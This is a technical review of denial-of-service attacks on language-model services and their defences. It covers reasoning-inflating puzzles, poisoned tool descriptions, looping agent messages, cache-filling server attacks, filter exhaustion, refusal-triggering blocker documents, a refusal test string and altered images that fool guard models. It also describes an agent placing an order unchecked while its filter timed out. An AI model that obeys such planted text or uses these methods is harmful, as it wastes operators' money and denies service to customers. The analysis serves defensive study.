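The paper's abstract highlights a ratio of 286.7 output tokens per input token. This ratio compares the attack's output with its own prompt and involves no benign input, so, as Gu and colleagues point out, it is not an amplification factor in their sense. In the table, even a benign mathematics problem has a ratio of nearly 97. The AIME problems and the AutoDoS prompts cause almost the same amount of output, but their ratios differ by a factor of 44 because the AutoDoS prompts are so long.

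Liu and colleagues justify using the ratio by arguing that the best attack uses the shortest prompt that still triggers nearly the maximum output, since this gives the highest ratio and therefore the highest cost to the provider. But by their own approximation, the cost of a request is proportional to its total input, reasoning and answer tokens, so if two prompts reach the same output limit, the longer one costs the provider slightly more. The table also shows the highest ratio and the highest output for different versions of the attack. The ratio would matter to an attacker who pays for input or can send only a little text, but it matters much less to the attacker they describe, a subscriber with a fixed number of messages.

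The other main figure, that the puzzles induce 6 to 7 times more tokens than benign queries, does compare like with like, though loosely, so it counts as an amplification factor. It corresponds to the average of the two benign sets, SimpleQA and SimpleBench. For the 256-token version, the factor is 16.2 against SimpleQA alone, 4.4 against SimpleBench alone, and only 1.6 against the AIME problems. The higher figures are probably more relevant to a shop whose customers ask about warranties, while a mathematics tutoring service might hardly notice the attack.

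Training the puzzle-writing model accounts for only part of the effect. When Liu and colleagues asked the same small model to write difficult puzzles without training it, the targets produced averages of 12,201 and 13,904 tokens, depending on whether the puzzle-writing model reasoned first. Those averages are about two-thirds to three-quarters of the best result with training. An unskilled attacker could produce most of the effect with a similar request or a book of competition problems.

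The averages also combine very different results from individual models. With the 256-token version, GPT-5 produced 6,783 tokens and MiniMax-M2 30,924. Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano averaged 32,530 tokens with the 128-token version, over 99% of the limit, so the limit largely determined that result. The newest models tested date from 2025, and their successors may well stop earlier or later on the same puzzles.

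### Planting the puzzle in a document

OverThink is the published attack that most resembles the descaling page. The attacker publishes a decoy problem in text that an application is likely to retrieve, and a reasoning model works on the decoy while answering someone else's question. The attacker doesn't need an account with the service or knowledge of the model's internals.

Gu and colleagues report increases of up to 46 times with a general decoy that could go into any document, and up to 7.8 times with one adapted to the document's subject. The answers stayed correct for their context, so users would have no reason to complain, and a monitor that checks only answer quality would miss the attack. The operator would have to check token counts to detect it.

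In tests by Liu and colleagues, the effect of the general version varied widely between models. MiniMax-M2 produced 31,498 tokens, about 33 times its SimpleQA average, while DeepSeek-R1 produced 1,067, a third more than its average. GPT-5 produced 11,301, more than with any version of ReasoningBomb. The two models without separate reasoning each produced 100 tokens or fewer. This fits the mechanism, since a model that gives a short answer without reasoning first doesn't work on the decoy.

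Other attacks also use documents that the model retrieves, but don't include a puzzle. Gu and colleagues describe RA-ICA, which adds documents to a collection so that the model writes unusually long answers when it retrieves them. It raised token use by up to 13.1 times without making the answers less accurate. Any such attack works only if the service retrieves the document, so the attacker has to compete with every other page on the subject, but one successful page can affect many customers.

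### What a few long requests do to a server

Li and colleagues tested their prompts on their own server, which ran an 8-billion-parameter model on four consumer graphics cards. They sent ten prompts a minute and allowed up to 32,768 tokens per answer. Each prompt kept the server busy for about four minutes. If that time had stayed constant, about 40 requests would have been in progress at once, and the response time did rise steadily until about the 40th prompt. After the 80th, caches for unfinished answers had filled the memory, and many requests failed or timed out.

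The server Li and colleagues tested was weak, and it slowed down significantly even when they limited answers to 256 tokens. Ten such answers a minute come to about 43 tokens a second, which a handful of ordinary customers could demand. The experiment shows convincingly how lengthy answers pile up, but it is weaker evidence for how a commercial service with far more capacity would perform.

In ThinkTrap's best-known result, throughput fell to as little as 1% of the original and response times grew up to 100 times longer. This result comes from a different server, with 16 Ascend processors, that received only five prompts a minute. It deserves less weight than the smaller experiment because the paper's detailed evaluation covers two other machines and doesn't explain how the result was obtained. Gu and colleagues say ThinkTrap uses 50 to 100 times more tokens than standard requests, but Li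 and colleagues report the hundredfold increase for response time and give no such figure for tokens.

Liu and colleagues simulated a mix of attackers and ordinary users on a server with eight A100 chips by replacing some of 100 simple factual questions with ReasoningBomb prompts. At a limit of 32,768 tokens, the attacks took 20.7% of the computing time when they made up 1% of requests, and 64.3% when they made up 10%. At 10%, an attack request must have taken about 16 times as long as an ordinary one on average. The number of ordinary questions answered per minute fell from 8.52 to 4.28.

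Part of that fall comes from the experiment's design, because replacing a tenth of the questions with attack prompts would cut ordinary answers by 10% even if those prompts took no extra computation. The simulated server also handled one request at a time, so every long answer blocked the whole queue. Commercial servers usually process many requests together, so a long one takes up memory and a share of the processor without blocking the rest. Gu and colleagues cite tests on servers of this kind in which longer answers alone did less damage than attacks aimed at the scheduler, the program that decides which request runs next.

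### The cost of a day's attack

The shop's assistant normally answers in 400 tokens. An attacker finds a prompt that makes it generate 16,000 and sends it ten times a minute for a day. At $10 per million output tokens, the price Li and colleagues list for Gemini 2.5 Pro in mid-2025, the output costs $2,304, compared with $57.60 for the same number of normal answers.

| | Ordinary requests | Attack requests |
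|---|---|---|
| Output tokens per request | 400 | 16,000 |
| Cost per request | $0.004 | $0.16 |
| Requests per day | 14,400 | 14,400 |
| Output tokens per day | 5.76 million | 230.4 million |
| Cost per day | $57.60 | $2,304 |

The calculation leaves out input tokens, which would add little to the total for short prompts. A limit of ten requests a minute would allow the requests in both columns. The total depends heavily on the model. GPT-5 averaged 6,783 tokens on the 256-token ReasoningBomb prompts, and at that length the same day's attack would cost about $977.

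If the shop offers its assistant for free and rents the model from a vendor, the shop pays the $2,304 and the attacker pays nothing. A company that runs a free service on its own machines loses electricity and capacity instead, which probably costs it less than the list price, since that price also has to cover the vendor's other costs and profit. With a fixed-fee subscription, the attacker pays the monthly fee and the provider covers whatever the requests cost beyond it. Liu and colleagues point out that an attacker can hold several subscriptions to get around the limit on each one.

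When several people or programs share an access key, the account holder pays for all of their use, and the bill may not show who caused the charges. One careless or hostile user can also spend the whole group's budget, which stops the service for everyone.

On a metered account the attacker pays the full $2,304, which makes the attack unattractive to anyone who only wants to cause a financial loss. An attacker can avoid the charge by using a stolen key, or by planting the prompt in a document, as with OverThink, so that whoever runs the application pays for the extra reasoning. Metering also doesn't protect other customers from delays. A provider that receives $2,304 for 230 million tokens has lost no money, but if its machines are already nearly full, everyone else's requests still have to wait.

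## Exhausting agents, shared servers and the filters themselves

In the attacks described so far, each request led to one answer, so the output limit also capped the damage a request could do. An agent is a system in which a model picks an action, such as searching a database, reads the result and picks again until it marks the task complete. Each round is a new call to the model with its own output limit, so if the limit is M tokens and the agent makes n calls, a single question can produce up to nM tokens.

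Luo, Dai and colleagues argue in *Autonomy Comes with Costs* that agents lack comprehensive controls on the resources they use, which exposes them to resource exhaustion. The extra work from such attacks also tends to fall on shared servers, so it can slow service for customers making ordinary requests.

### Tool calls that prolong a task

Suppose the kettle shop's assistant checks deliveries through a courier's tool. Many such tools connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking models to outside tools. The tool's server gives the model a text description of what the tool does and what information each call needs. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used this text to make agents do unnecessary work.

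The attacker must control or impersonate the tool's server, but doesn't alter the model, the agent or the customer's question. The attack begins only when the agent calls the tool for a legitimate reason. The altered text describes the lookup as a procedure with several stages, in which the model must write a long filler sequence into each call. After each call, the server reports progress and requests the next stage. If the model abbreviates the sequence, the server returns a format error and repeats the request. After the last stage, it returns the genuine delivery date, so the customer gets a correct answer.

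Zhou, Zheng and colleagues tested six models on 464 queries from two public collections of tool-use tasks, ToolBench and BFCL, with a limit of 16,384 tokens per call. The table shows the largest and smallest increases and one in between.

| Model and task collection | Normal output tokens | Output tokens under attack | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, BFCL | 87 | 57,255 | 658 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, ToolBench | 260 | 81,830 | 315 |
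| Seed-32B, ToolBench | 1,298 | 85,037 | 66 |

The headline figure of 658 times the cost counts only output tokens and depends heavily on how few tokens the model normally produces. Seed-32B produced almost 50% more tokens than Mistral Large, but its multiplier was a tenth as large.

An automated search refined the wording of the tool text. A fixed, handwritten version still produced between 32,853 and 71,032 tokens per query, so a hostile server wouldn't need the search to drive up token use. But the refined version was more reliable, producing both the long chain of calls and a correct answer in 76% to 96% of cases. The normal tools led to a correct answer in 84% to 100%.

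On a server with eight H200 chips handling 25 queries at a time, the attack cut the throughput of an unrelated workload by 35% to 66% and raised peak KV cache use from below 1% to between 35% and 74%. Two safety models that examined the complete record of each task flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks. Those models are meant to detect unsafe content, and there is none in a long delivery lookup.

The agent was a simulator with canned tool results, and each task needed only one tool. A production agent might give up sooner, or have more tools to loop through.

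Tool text can also prevent the task from finishing at all. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) describes an agent that writes small programs to operate its tools. One tool's description includes an instruction to always refresh the session after connecting to a database, but refreshing cancels the connection. The program fails, and the agent writes another that follows the same instruction and fails again. When an agent makes its tool calls one at a time, a person can step in between failed attempts, but automatic rewriting removes that opportunity.

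### Messages that circulate among agents

Agents increasingly send work to each other, so a loop can spread from one agent to others. *Mobius Injection* (Liang, 2026) describes a message with no stopping condition. Each agent that processes it triggers further processing, and the message changes as it circulates. The attacker only has to get one such message to an agent, for example from another agent that communicates with it.

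Token use can rise quickly if the message grows as agents pass it on. If it starts at 500 tokens and gains another 500 at each hop, after 50 hops the agents have read 500 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 637,500 tokens, compared with 25,000 if the length had stayed the same.

The experiments covered six agents, three of them coding agents, and 12 models. According to Gu and colleagues, a single agent made up to 51 times as many calls as normal. With several agents, the 95th-percentile latency (the time within which 95% of requests finish) rose by a factor of up to 229. These figures don't show whether the delayed requests came from bystanders or from the attack itself, so they are weaker evidence of harm to other users than the throughput test on tool calls.

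Some loops end almost at once. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) describes an attack on CrewAI, a framework for teams of agents, while its agents read customer reviews before buying a product. A hostile review site contains instructions for one agent to seek verification from a second, and for the second to hand the matter back to the first. CrewAI treats a delegated task as complete only when the other agent has responded, so neither can finish. The framework reports an error and ends the run. The attack requires control of the text on the pages, which the experiment assumed the attacker already had. The customer gets no result, but the operator probably pays very little, so a monitor that checks only for high costs would miss this failure.

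### Filling a shared server's memory

Servers that process many requests together generally use continuous batching, in which the scheduler adds a waiting request to the batch as soon as any other request finishes. Short requests can therefore start and finish while a long one runs.

In *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured how well this protects ordinary users. They ran an 8-billion-parameter model on an L40S chip using vLLM, a popular open-source serving program. When 50% to 75% of requests were LoopLLM attacks, which make a model repeat itself, ordinary users waited only 3% to 5.7% longer for their first token, and each later token took about 7% longer.

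The protection fails when the KV cache is full. In Wang and colleagues' attack, Fill and Squeeze, the attacker first sends prompts that produce long answers until little memory remains. The scheduler admits requests in order of arrival, so if the next one needs more memory than is free, every request behind it waits, even those that would fit. The attacker then adds short requests to keep the memory at its limit. Each can force the scheduler to interrupt a running request and restore its cache later, so a few extra tokens from the attacker can make the server process thousands again.

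The attacker is an ordinary customer who can't see the server's memory. But tokens arrive more slowly as the cache fills, so the attacker can estimate how full it is from the timing of their own answers. They need a similar server to calibrate the estimate, and several accounts if the provider limits each account.

The table gives ordinary users' average wait for the first token, in seconds. The Fill and Squeeze results are for the version with plain-text prompts. ExtendAttack makes a model decode obscured text, which lengthens its reasoning.

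| Model | No attack | Engorgio | LoopLLM | ExtendAttack | Fill and Squeeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 1.80 | 0.85 | 11.05 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.13 | 0.13 | 3.46 | 10.55 | 97.83 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 8B | 0.08 | 0.10 | 1.07 | 13.29 | 5.31 |

The wait was about 742 times as long as normal on Gemma3-12B and about 75 times as long on Qwen3-8B, where at least one user in a hundred waited more than 400 seconds. Each run cost the attacker less than a dollar at the assumed prices.

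Wang and colleagues' own table doesn't fully support their conclusion that attacks on answer length are largely ineffective against modern servers. ExtendAttack doesn't take the state of the memory into account, yet it delayed the first token about 80-fold on Gemma3-12B and did more damage than Fill and Squeeze on the DeepSeek model. It probably filled the cache even though it wasn't designed to. The reassuring result of 3% to 5.7% seems to apply only while the server has spare memory.

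They also report that Fill and Squeeze slows the first token 20 to 280 times, but this compares it with the three earlier attacks rather than with normal service. Averaging the three ratios for each model gives roughly that range, and Engorgio dominates the average because it hardly changed the wait. On Qwen3-8B, the wait was about six times as long as with LoopLLM. Gu and colleagues wrongly list the 20-to-280 figure among factors relative to benign use.

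The main tests used a single chip, vLLM's default settings and no limit on the memory one customer could occupy. Spreading the model over four chips weakened the attack considerably, and eight chips neutralised it. During busy periods, ordinary traffic had already filled part of the cache, which reduced the attacker's costs by about 40%. A large provider with spare memory is therefore a much harder target than a small company whose server is often nearly full.

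### Trapping a filter in its own analysis

Some operators use a second language model as the filter for an agent. Before each action, this model reads the proposed action and the documents it is based on, writes an analysis and gives a verdict. It can consider context in ways a small classifier can't, but the agent has to wait for the verdict.

*From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026; not the team that attacked tool calls) describes an attack that made these filters reason far longer than necessary. The attacker only has to place text where an agent will read it, such as on a web page or in a code repository file. They prepare the text on a local model and need no access to the target filter.

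A planted puzzle works poorly against a filter instructed to judge safety, because the filter treats the puzzle as material to inspect. Six earlier attacks, including OverThink and ReasoningBomb, lengthened one filter's reasoning by at most 20%. Zhou, Wang and colleagues instead wrote text that imitates a safety review, with extra risk categories to assess and extra steps to complete. The filter follows this text as its own procedure, and in many cases it begins to repeat itself.

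Across eight models, including one the researchers had used to develop the text, the reasoning became 13 to 63 times as long. They describe this as an increase in tokens, but these tests counted characters. The longest analysis, from Qwen3.5-9B, ran to more than 520,000 characters, 26 times the model's normal length of about 20,000.

The highest latency was 730.8 seconds for one check, 148 times as long as normal, in the multi-agent framework LangGraph with a reasoning model as the filter. On average, checks took 8 times as long when the poisoned text was in messages between agents and 1.6 times as long when it was in the user's own instruction. A typical poisoned message would therefore cause a noticeable but much shorter delay.

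In one arrangement, four worker agents shared a filter that handled one check at a time. A single poisoned worker reduced the system's throughput by 23.3%, and the others waited between 113 and 146 seconds.

Text in a shared file can cause the same delay repeatedly. In tests with OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, hostile text in a project's README file (its introductory documentation) made the security reasoning, on average, about 26 times as long. Zhou, Wang and colleagues estimate that this would increase the time one task spends on security checks from 138 seconds to 59 minutes. The file stays in the repository, so it can affect every developer whose agent reads it.

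Filters that write little are harder to attack this way. ShieldAgent, which its developers trained to give brief verdicts, normally writes about 170 tokens per check. Zhou, Wang and colleagues increased this 18-fold, but only by forcing the model to continue past its normal stopping point, which an attacker who can only edit a web page can't do. A classifier that returns only a score has no analysis to lengthen, but it may still fail to detect the attack. One built to detect prompt injection scored the hostile texts below 0.001.

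### From extra work to an outage

A large amplification factor doesn't necessarily cause an outage. If a filter normally takes 5% of the response time and an attack slows it 28-fold, a customer who usually waits 2 seconds would wait 4.7 seconds. That might only be annoying, but if the shop's payment page times out after 4 seconds, the purchase fails.

Queues can turn a modest increase in work into a very long wait. Suppose the shop's agents share one filter that takes 1 second per check and handles one check at a time. It receives 36 checks a minute at random moments, so it is busy 60% of the time. Now a small share of the checks involve a poisoned page and take 30 seconds. The average wait before a check begins is

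W = λE[S²] / (2(1 − λE[S]))

where λ is the number of checks arriving per second (0.6 here), S is the time one check takes and E[·] means the average. The product λE[S] is the share of the filter's capacity that the checks require. The formula applies only while that share is below 100%.

| Share of checks that are poisoned | Capacity required | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 0.75 seconds |
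| 1% | 77% | 13 seconds |
| 2% | 95% | 110 seconds |
| 3% | 112% | Keeps growing |

When 1% of checks are poisoned, the filter has 29% more work, but the average wait is almost 18 times as long because each long check delays every request that arrives while it is running. At 3%, work arrives faster than the filter can do it, and the backlog grows by about seven minutes of work for every hour of the attack.

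Spare capacity makes a large difference. If the same filter received only 12 checks a minute, the average wait with 3% of them poisoned would be about 4.5 seconds.

Gu and colleagues measured the effects of GateDrain, an attack on image-recognition systems in which a small model on a device handles easy images and sends uncertain ones to a larger model in the cloud. Slightly altered images made the small model uncertain more often, which multiplied the cloud model's workload by 2.16 without additional requests from users. In one simulated case near full capacity, the 99th-percentile latency for benign users rose more than tenfold. Under other arrival patterns, it rose by a factor of about 2 to 13.

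A timeout limits how long poisoned pages can hold up the queue. In the shop's example, stopping every check after 5 seconds would reduce the average wait with 3% of pages poisoned to about 1.6 seconds. But the filter then gives no verdict on the poisoned pages, so the operator needs a fallback policy, a rule for what the agent does when it gets no verdict.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues tested a web-browsing agent on ten shopping tasks, with a 30-second timeout on the filter's checks. The agent completed five tasks without an attack. Under attack, it completed six if the system allowed unchecked actions and three if it blocked them, but ten tasks are too few to draw firm conclusions from these differences. More worryingly, in one task under the permissive policy, the agent filled in payment details and placed an order while the attack caused ten of the filter's checks to time out. Under the strict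 policy, the system blocked 34 of the agent's 55 actions, so the timeout itself denied service. Stricter blocking is probably better for payments, where a failed purchase usually does less harm than an unauthorised one, but a shop might reasonably let an agent continue browsing product pages after a timeout.

### Recognising an attack in a real outage

All the measurements above come from researchers' experiments, so they show what an attacker could do but not how often anyone does it. The cause of a real outage is harder to identify, because ordinary network flooding, a stolen access key and a prompt that requires heavy computation can all lead to slow responses or a large bill. The operator's logs should help to distinguish them.

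| Cause | Number of requests | Work per request | Caller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network flood | Far above normal | Often normal or very small | Often many unfamiliar addresses |
| Stolen key | Often above normal | Often normal | A valid account, in the wrong hands |
| Expensive prompt or document | Possibly normal | Far above normal | Possibly an innocent customer |

The Sourcegraph incident involved a leaked administrator token, so it belongs with cases of stolen keys and is not evidence for attacks such as ReasoningBomb or Fill and Squeeze.

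These categories can overlap. Someone with a stolen key might also send prompts that take a lot of compute, and a single message to an operator's agents can start a loop that generates enough calls to look like a flood to the model's provider.

High work per request doesn't prove hostile intent either. A developer could easily write the contradictory database instructions by accident, and the agent would loop the same way. To establish that an attack took place, an investigator would need the text that started the loop and some evidence of who put it there, and an operator who keeps only request counts and monthly bills would have neither.

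## Denying service by triggering refusals

An attacker can also stop the shop's assistant from answering by triggering a refusal. Suppose someone posts a kettle review that includes a request for help with making a weapon. When a customer asks whether the warranty covers a cracked lid, the service retrieves the review along with the warranty page, and the model declines to help. This attack doesn't increase computation, so Gu and colleagues treat it separately from latency attacks, and limits on tokens, calls or time won't prevent it.

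The review can affect a stranger's question, even if the reviewer never uses the assistant, because the model receives the question and the retrieved documents as one input. A filter that scores the combined text gives it a single score, and a model that refuses usually refuses the whole request.

| Hostile content | How it gets into a request | What refuses | When the effect ends |
|---|---|---|---|
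| Blocker document | The service retrieves it for a particular question | Usually the main model | When someone removes it, or retrieval stops selecting it |
| Altered prompt template | The user's own software adds it to every request | A filter or the main model | When someone repairs the template |
| Altered image | A user finds it online and uploads it | An image filter | When the user picks another image |
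| Refusal-trigger string | Any text in the context can contain it | The model vendor's classifier | When the application removes it from the conversation |

### Blocker documents

In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) use the term "blocker" for a single document that prevents a retrieval system from answering a chosen question. A business could use one to keep bad reviews out of AI-generated summaries. Customers would have little reason to suspect an attack, since responses citing a lack of information are common.

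The blocker begins with a copy of the question, and retrieval selected the blocker over 97% of the time. An automated search adjusts the remaining 50 tokens, keeping the version that brings the system's response closest to a refusal. The attacker sees only the system's answers. At the reported averages, making one blocker takes about 5,000 test questions, which an attentive operator might notice.

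On six small and medium-sized open models, blockers stopped 28% to 73% of the questions the system had answered before. The same documents stopped at most 13% on larger and commercial models. Blockers that Shafran and colleagues made directly for three commercial models stopped one to three questions out of ten, but ten questions are too few for a reliable rate. The optimised text is mostly gibberish, so a check for improbable wording detects it easily. A plainly worded instruction to refuse is harder to detect this way and often worked better. Training the model to ignore instructions in retrieved data reduced the success rate of such instructions to between 0% and 10%.

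In *Hoist with His Own Petard*, Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025) used a harmful request as the trigger, as in the kettle review. They planted text instructing the model to ignore the other material and deal with the harmful request, which the model refuses because of its safety training. This text is both a prompt injection and a harmful request, and its effect is denial of service. GPT-4 failed to answer 79% of the target questions in one collection and about 25% in two others. The planted text reached the model for at least four in five questions in every collection, so retrieval explains little of the difference. Suo and colleagues also count "I don't know" as a success, so some of these failures may not be safety refusals.

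One planted document can block several questions. An attacker who knew the retrieval model's internals stopped GPT-3.5 from answering 92% of 4,232 questions by planting 785 documents in a collection of 5.2 million.

The two teams disagree about whether retrieving more documents weakens the attack. In Shafran and colleagues' tests, going from three documents to ten cut the attack's success rate from 60% to 51% on one model and from 72% to 26% on another. Suo and colleagues found that their attack became slightly more effective. They attribute this to the strength of their planted texts, but their collection also contained many of them, so a wider search may have retrieved more hostile documents.

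A blocker can also work without causing a refusal. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) planted documents that make a model write fluent answers with no useful content. The shop's assistant might discuss lids and warranties at length and mention conflicting sources, but never say whether the warranty applies. Over 79% of responses became empty like this, and fewer than 15% were open refusals. The documents also read naturally enough to pass the check for improbable wording. Counting refusals would miss most of this attack, so an operator would have to measure whether answers are useful.

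### Safe inputs that filters reject

Some attacks make a filter flag harmless content. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, assume that the attacker can change a prompt template, the fixed text that a user's software adds to each request. The attacker might exploit a flaw in the software or persuade people to download a malicious template. Someone with that access could break the software instead, but a few odd words in a template are harder to notice, and the user would probably blame the filter.

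An attacker with access to the internals of Llama Guard 3, a filter from Meta, could make it reject 97% of safe requests by adding about 30 characters of ordinary English words. The attack worked best on short requests and when the added text was always in the same place. Without that access, a search still found texts of about 12 characters that blocked 85% of safe requests.

GPT-4o refused at most 16% of requests under the same kind of attack. This may be because GPT-4o has a question to answer, while Llama Guard only labels text as safe or unsafe. Zhang, Xiong and Mao suggest that reasoning protects GPT-4o, but this is less likely because it doesn't generate separate reasoning tokens. Texts made for Llama Guard 3 worked only 0.7% of the time on GPT-4o, though they blocked 66% of requests on the previous version of Llama Guard.

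Images are an easier route because people constantly reuse pictures they find online. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, altered photographs of everyday scenes so that multimodal filters, which check images and text together, would reject them. They changed each colour value by at most 8 or 16 steps out of 255, which they say people won't notice. An attacker who posts such a picture can't know what users will type alongside it. The method therefore moves the filter's internal representation of the image towards those of many unsafe images, and checks the result against a set of sample prompts. The success rate was 38% with one unsafe image as the reference and 85% with a hundred.

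The attack succeeded in 70% to 86% of attempts across four filters and two image collections, when tested with realistic user requests that weren't used in its search. An earlier method succeeded in 55% to 69%. The abstract's figure of 84% is for one filter, one collection and the larger change to the image. Compressing the images reduced one result from 78% to 71%, and smoothing them reduced it to 61%.

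An attacker can also choose which violation the filter reports. Shi and colleagues made Llama Guard 3 Vision label harmless pictures as violent crime or as sex-related crime about 80% of the time. If a service automatically suspends accounts for such violations, an innocent user could lose their account.

The main limitation is that the attacker needs the filter's weights. Images made for one filter fooled the others less than 4% of the time. Shi and colleagues see this as an advantage for an attacker who runs a competing service, because that service would keep working. But it also makes a company with a private filter much safer from this attack than one that uses a public model unchanged.

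### A test string that became an attack

Anthropic published a string of characters that made its Claude models return a refusal every time, so that developers could check that their software handles refusals properly without having to send prohibited requests. Antivirus companies similarly use a harmless test file that their products detect on purpose.

The string also worked when somebody else supplied it. Frichette's *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* lists user messages, retrieved documents, tool results and shared chats as possible entry points. The attacker didn't need to optimise anything or know much about the target, and a refusal confirmed that the service ran on Claude. Anthropic's documentation warns that refusals continue until the application removes or changes the refused turn. If an application stored the conversation and sent it back with each new message, one participant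 in a group chat could therefore make the assistant refuse everyone's messages until someone cleaned the history.

*The Refusal String Attack* (2026), a self-published account written in the voice of an AI agent, reports that someone carried out this attack by leaving the string on the agent's Wikipedia talk page. Every scheduled run that fetched the page then ended at once. Nobody appears to have verified the account, but the attack it describes requires only the ability to edit a public page. In *Blocking Claude*, a website owner describes using the same string to stop the model from reading the site. The string worked only in certain parts of a page, and Claude often used a stored copy instead of fetching the new version.

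Forcing a refusal can also help someone avoid inspection. If a company uses a model to check documents for policy violations, a document that triggers a refusal might go unchecked. Frichette mentions that users could escape automated enforcement this way. Operators should therefore never count a refusal as a pass.

According to Frichette, Anthropic had patched the behaviour by May 2026, and the string no longer works. The patch doesn't affect blocker documents or altered images, which exploit the ordinary judgement of a model or filter rather than a test feature.

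### False positives on purpose

Suppose the shop's filter blocks text that scores 0.9 or more, and the shop lowers the threshold to 0.5 to catch more planted instructions. A hostile reviewer can then cause refusals more easily, because the text only has to score 0.5.

A low false-positive rate offers less protection than it seems to, because it describes ordinary traffic and an attacker can search for the exceptions. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts, an attacker trying harmless texts at random will need about 100 attempts on average to find one that is flagged. At 0.1%, they will need about 1,000, which is still feasible for a program. They can then reuse that text in any number of reviews. Shi and colleagues' filters flagged at most 0.4% of the unaltered inputs, partly because the team had removed images and prompts that caused false alarms. The attack still succeeded most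 of the time.

The best test of this trade-off would be to attack one filter at several thresholds. The nearest evidence comes from Shafran and colleagues, who compared three models of similar size. Llama-2-7B had the best score for avoiding toxic output and was also the easiest to block. Three models are a very small sample, and caution about harmful content can't be the only cause, because blockers designed to produce "not enough information" worked about as well on Llama-2-7B as those designed to produce a safety refusal.

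Repairing the filter is difficult too. Zhang, Xiong and Mao tried two existing defences, one of which randomly alters the input before the filter checks it. Both reduced the attack's success, but the filter then caught fewer than 30% of unsafe requests and flagged more than 10% of safe ones.

Raising the filter's threshold would do little against Suo and colleagues' documents, which contain an openly harmful request that any good filter should flag. The mistake is to refuse the customer's request because of the flagged document, so how the service responds to a flag matters more here than the threshold.

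### Choosing a response to third-party content

Refusing the whole request is the simplest response, but it gives the attacker what they want. It also lets a single false positive block the whole request. If the assistant reads a warranty page and 12 reviews, and the filter independently flags each harmless document 1% of the time, it will refuse about 12% of requests (1 − 0.99¹³) even when there is no attack.

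Dropping only the flagged document is usually much better, because the hostile reviewer then removes only their own review. But the filter has to score each document separately before the service combines them, so it may miss an attack spread over several documents. The service should also drop the smallest piece it can. If it drops a whole web page because of one comment, anyone who can comment on the page can hide it from the assistant.

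The main model's refusals are harder to handle because they don't necessarily identify the document responsible. The service could retry with half of the documents and keep halving the set until it finds the one responsible. With 13 documents and one causing the refusals, this takes about four extra calls, provided the model refuses consistently. The operator should limit these retries, because otherwise an attacker can use them to increase computation.

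Asking the user makes sense when the flagged item is essential to the request. The service can't drop a photograph that a customer wants to edit, but the customer can confirm that it shows only a kettle. Asking works only when the check protects the user from somebody else. If the check is meant to stop users from uploading prohibited images, the service can't rely on their answers and may need a human reviewer. Frequent questions also lead people to click through without reading, and Shi and colleagues warn that frustrated users may turn the filter off. A scheduled agent, like the one in the Wikipedia account, may have nobody to ask.

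The service can also offer a reduced version. Frichette suggests a stored answer, a fixed rule or a transfer to a human. For example, the shop could show the standard warranty terms or let the assistant answer without access to refunds and payments. These suggestions are sensible, but Frichette does not measure how well they work. A stored answer takes little computation but may be out of date, and an attacker who triggers many transfers can keep the shop's staff busy.

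A full refusal is still reasonable when a wrong action would be hard to reverse and the service can't isolate the suspicious text. If a flagged document contains the bank details for a refund, the assistant should stop the payment but can still answer the question about the lid. It should also remove the document from the stored conversation so the customer's next question doesn't fail for the same reason.

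## Detecting resource exhaustion and limiting it

Limits on tokens and time are the main defence against prompts that add computation, largely because filters have trouble recognising such prompts from their text.

The amount of computation a prompt uses depends on the model as well as the text. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the same ReasoningBomb puzzles produced more than ten times as much output on some models as on others, but a filter that processes only the prompt would give each puzzle the same score whichever model receives it.

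| Signal | When it is available | Attacks it can catch | Attacks it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Before generation | Nonsense strings, such as Engorgio's | Readable text, such as AutoDoS and ReasoningBomb |
| Input length | Before generation | AutoDoS | ReasoningBomb, ThinkTrap |
| Predicted output length | After prefill | Possibly ReasoningBomb, but untested | Prompts that the predictor underestimates |
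| Repetition in the output | During generation | LoopLLM | Puzzles that cause varied reasoning |
| Tokens generated so far | During generation | Any attack that lengthens a single answer | Loops of many short calls |

### Signals in the prompt

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. For a text of N tokens it is

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)),

where p is the probability the model gave to each token after processing the ones before it. A perplexity of 15 means the model was about as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among 15 equally likely tokens.

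In *PD3F*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the perplexity of three attacks on small open models. GCG-DoS uses nonsense strings found by an automated search, P-DoS relies on a poisoned example in the model's training data, and AutoDoS gives the model a large task in ordinary language.

| Input | Llama 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 14.6 | 15.6 | 11.6 |
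| AutoDoS | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| P-DoS | 249 | 287 | 197 |
| GCG-DoS | 5,104 | 843 | 17,212 |

A perplexity threshold of 100 would separate GCG-DoS and P-DoS from ordinary questions. AutoDoS would pass, because its text is more predictable than that of an ordinary question. A second threshold for unusually low perplexity might catch it, but could also block a customer who pastes in standard warranty wording.

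Checking input length works better against AutoDoS, whose prompts are thousands of tokens long. Few of the kettle shop's customers would type that much, though a service that summarises contracts routinely receives inputs of that length. The check doesn't help against ReasoningBomb, whose prompts averaged between 60 and 375 tokens depending on the version, or against ThinkTrap's 20-token prompts. With OverThink, the extra text is in a retrieved document, and the customer's own message is of ordinary length.

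An operator can also ask a language model to check the prompt for signs of an attack. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, this caught all the AutoDoS and GCG-DoS prompts but none of the P-DoS prompts. That is unsurprising, since the fault in P-DoS is in the model's weights.

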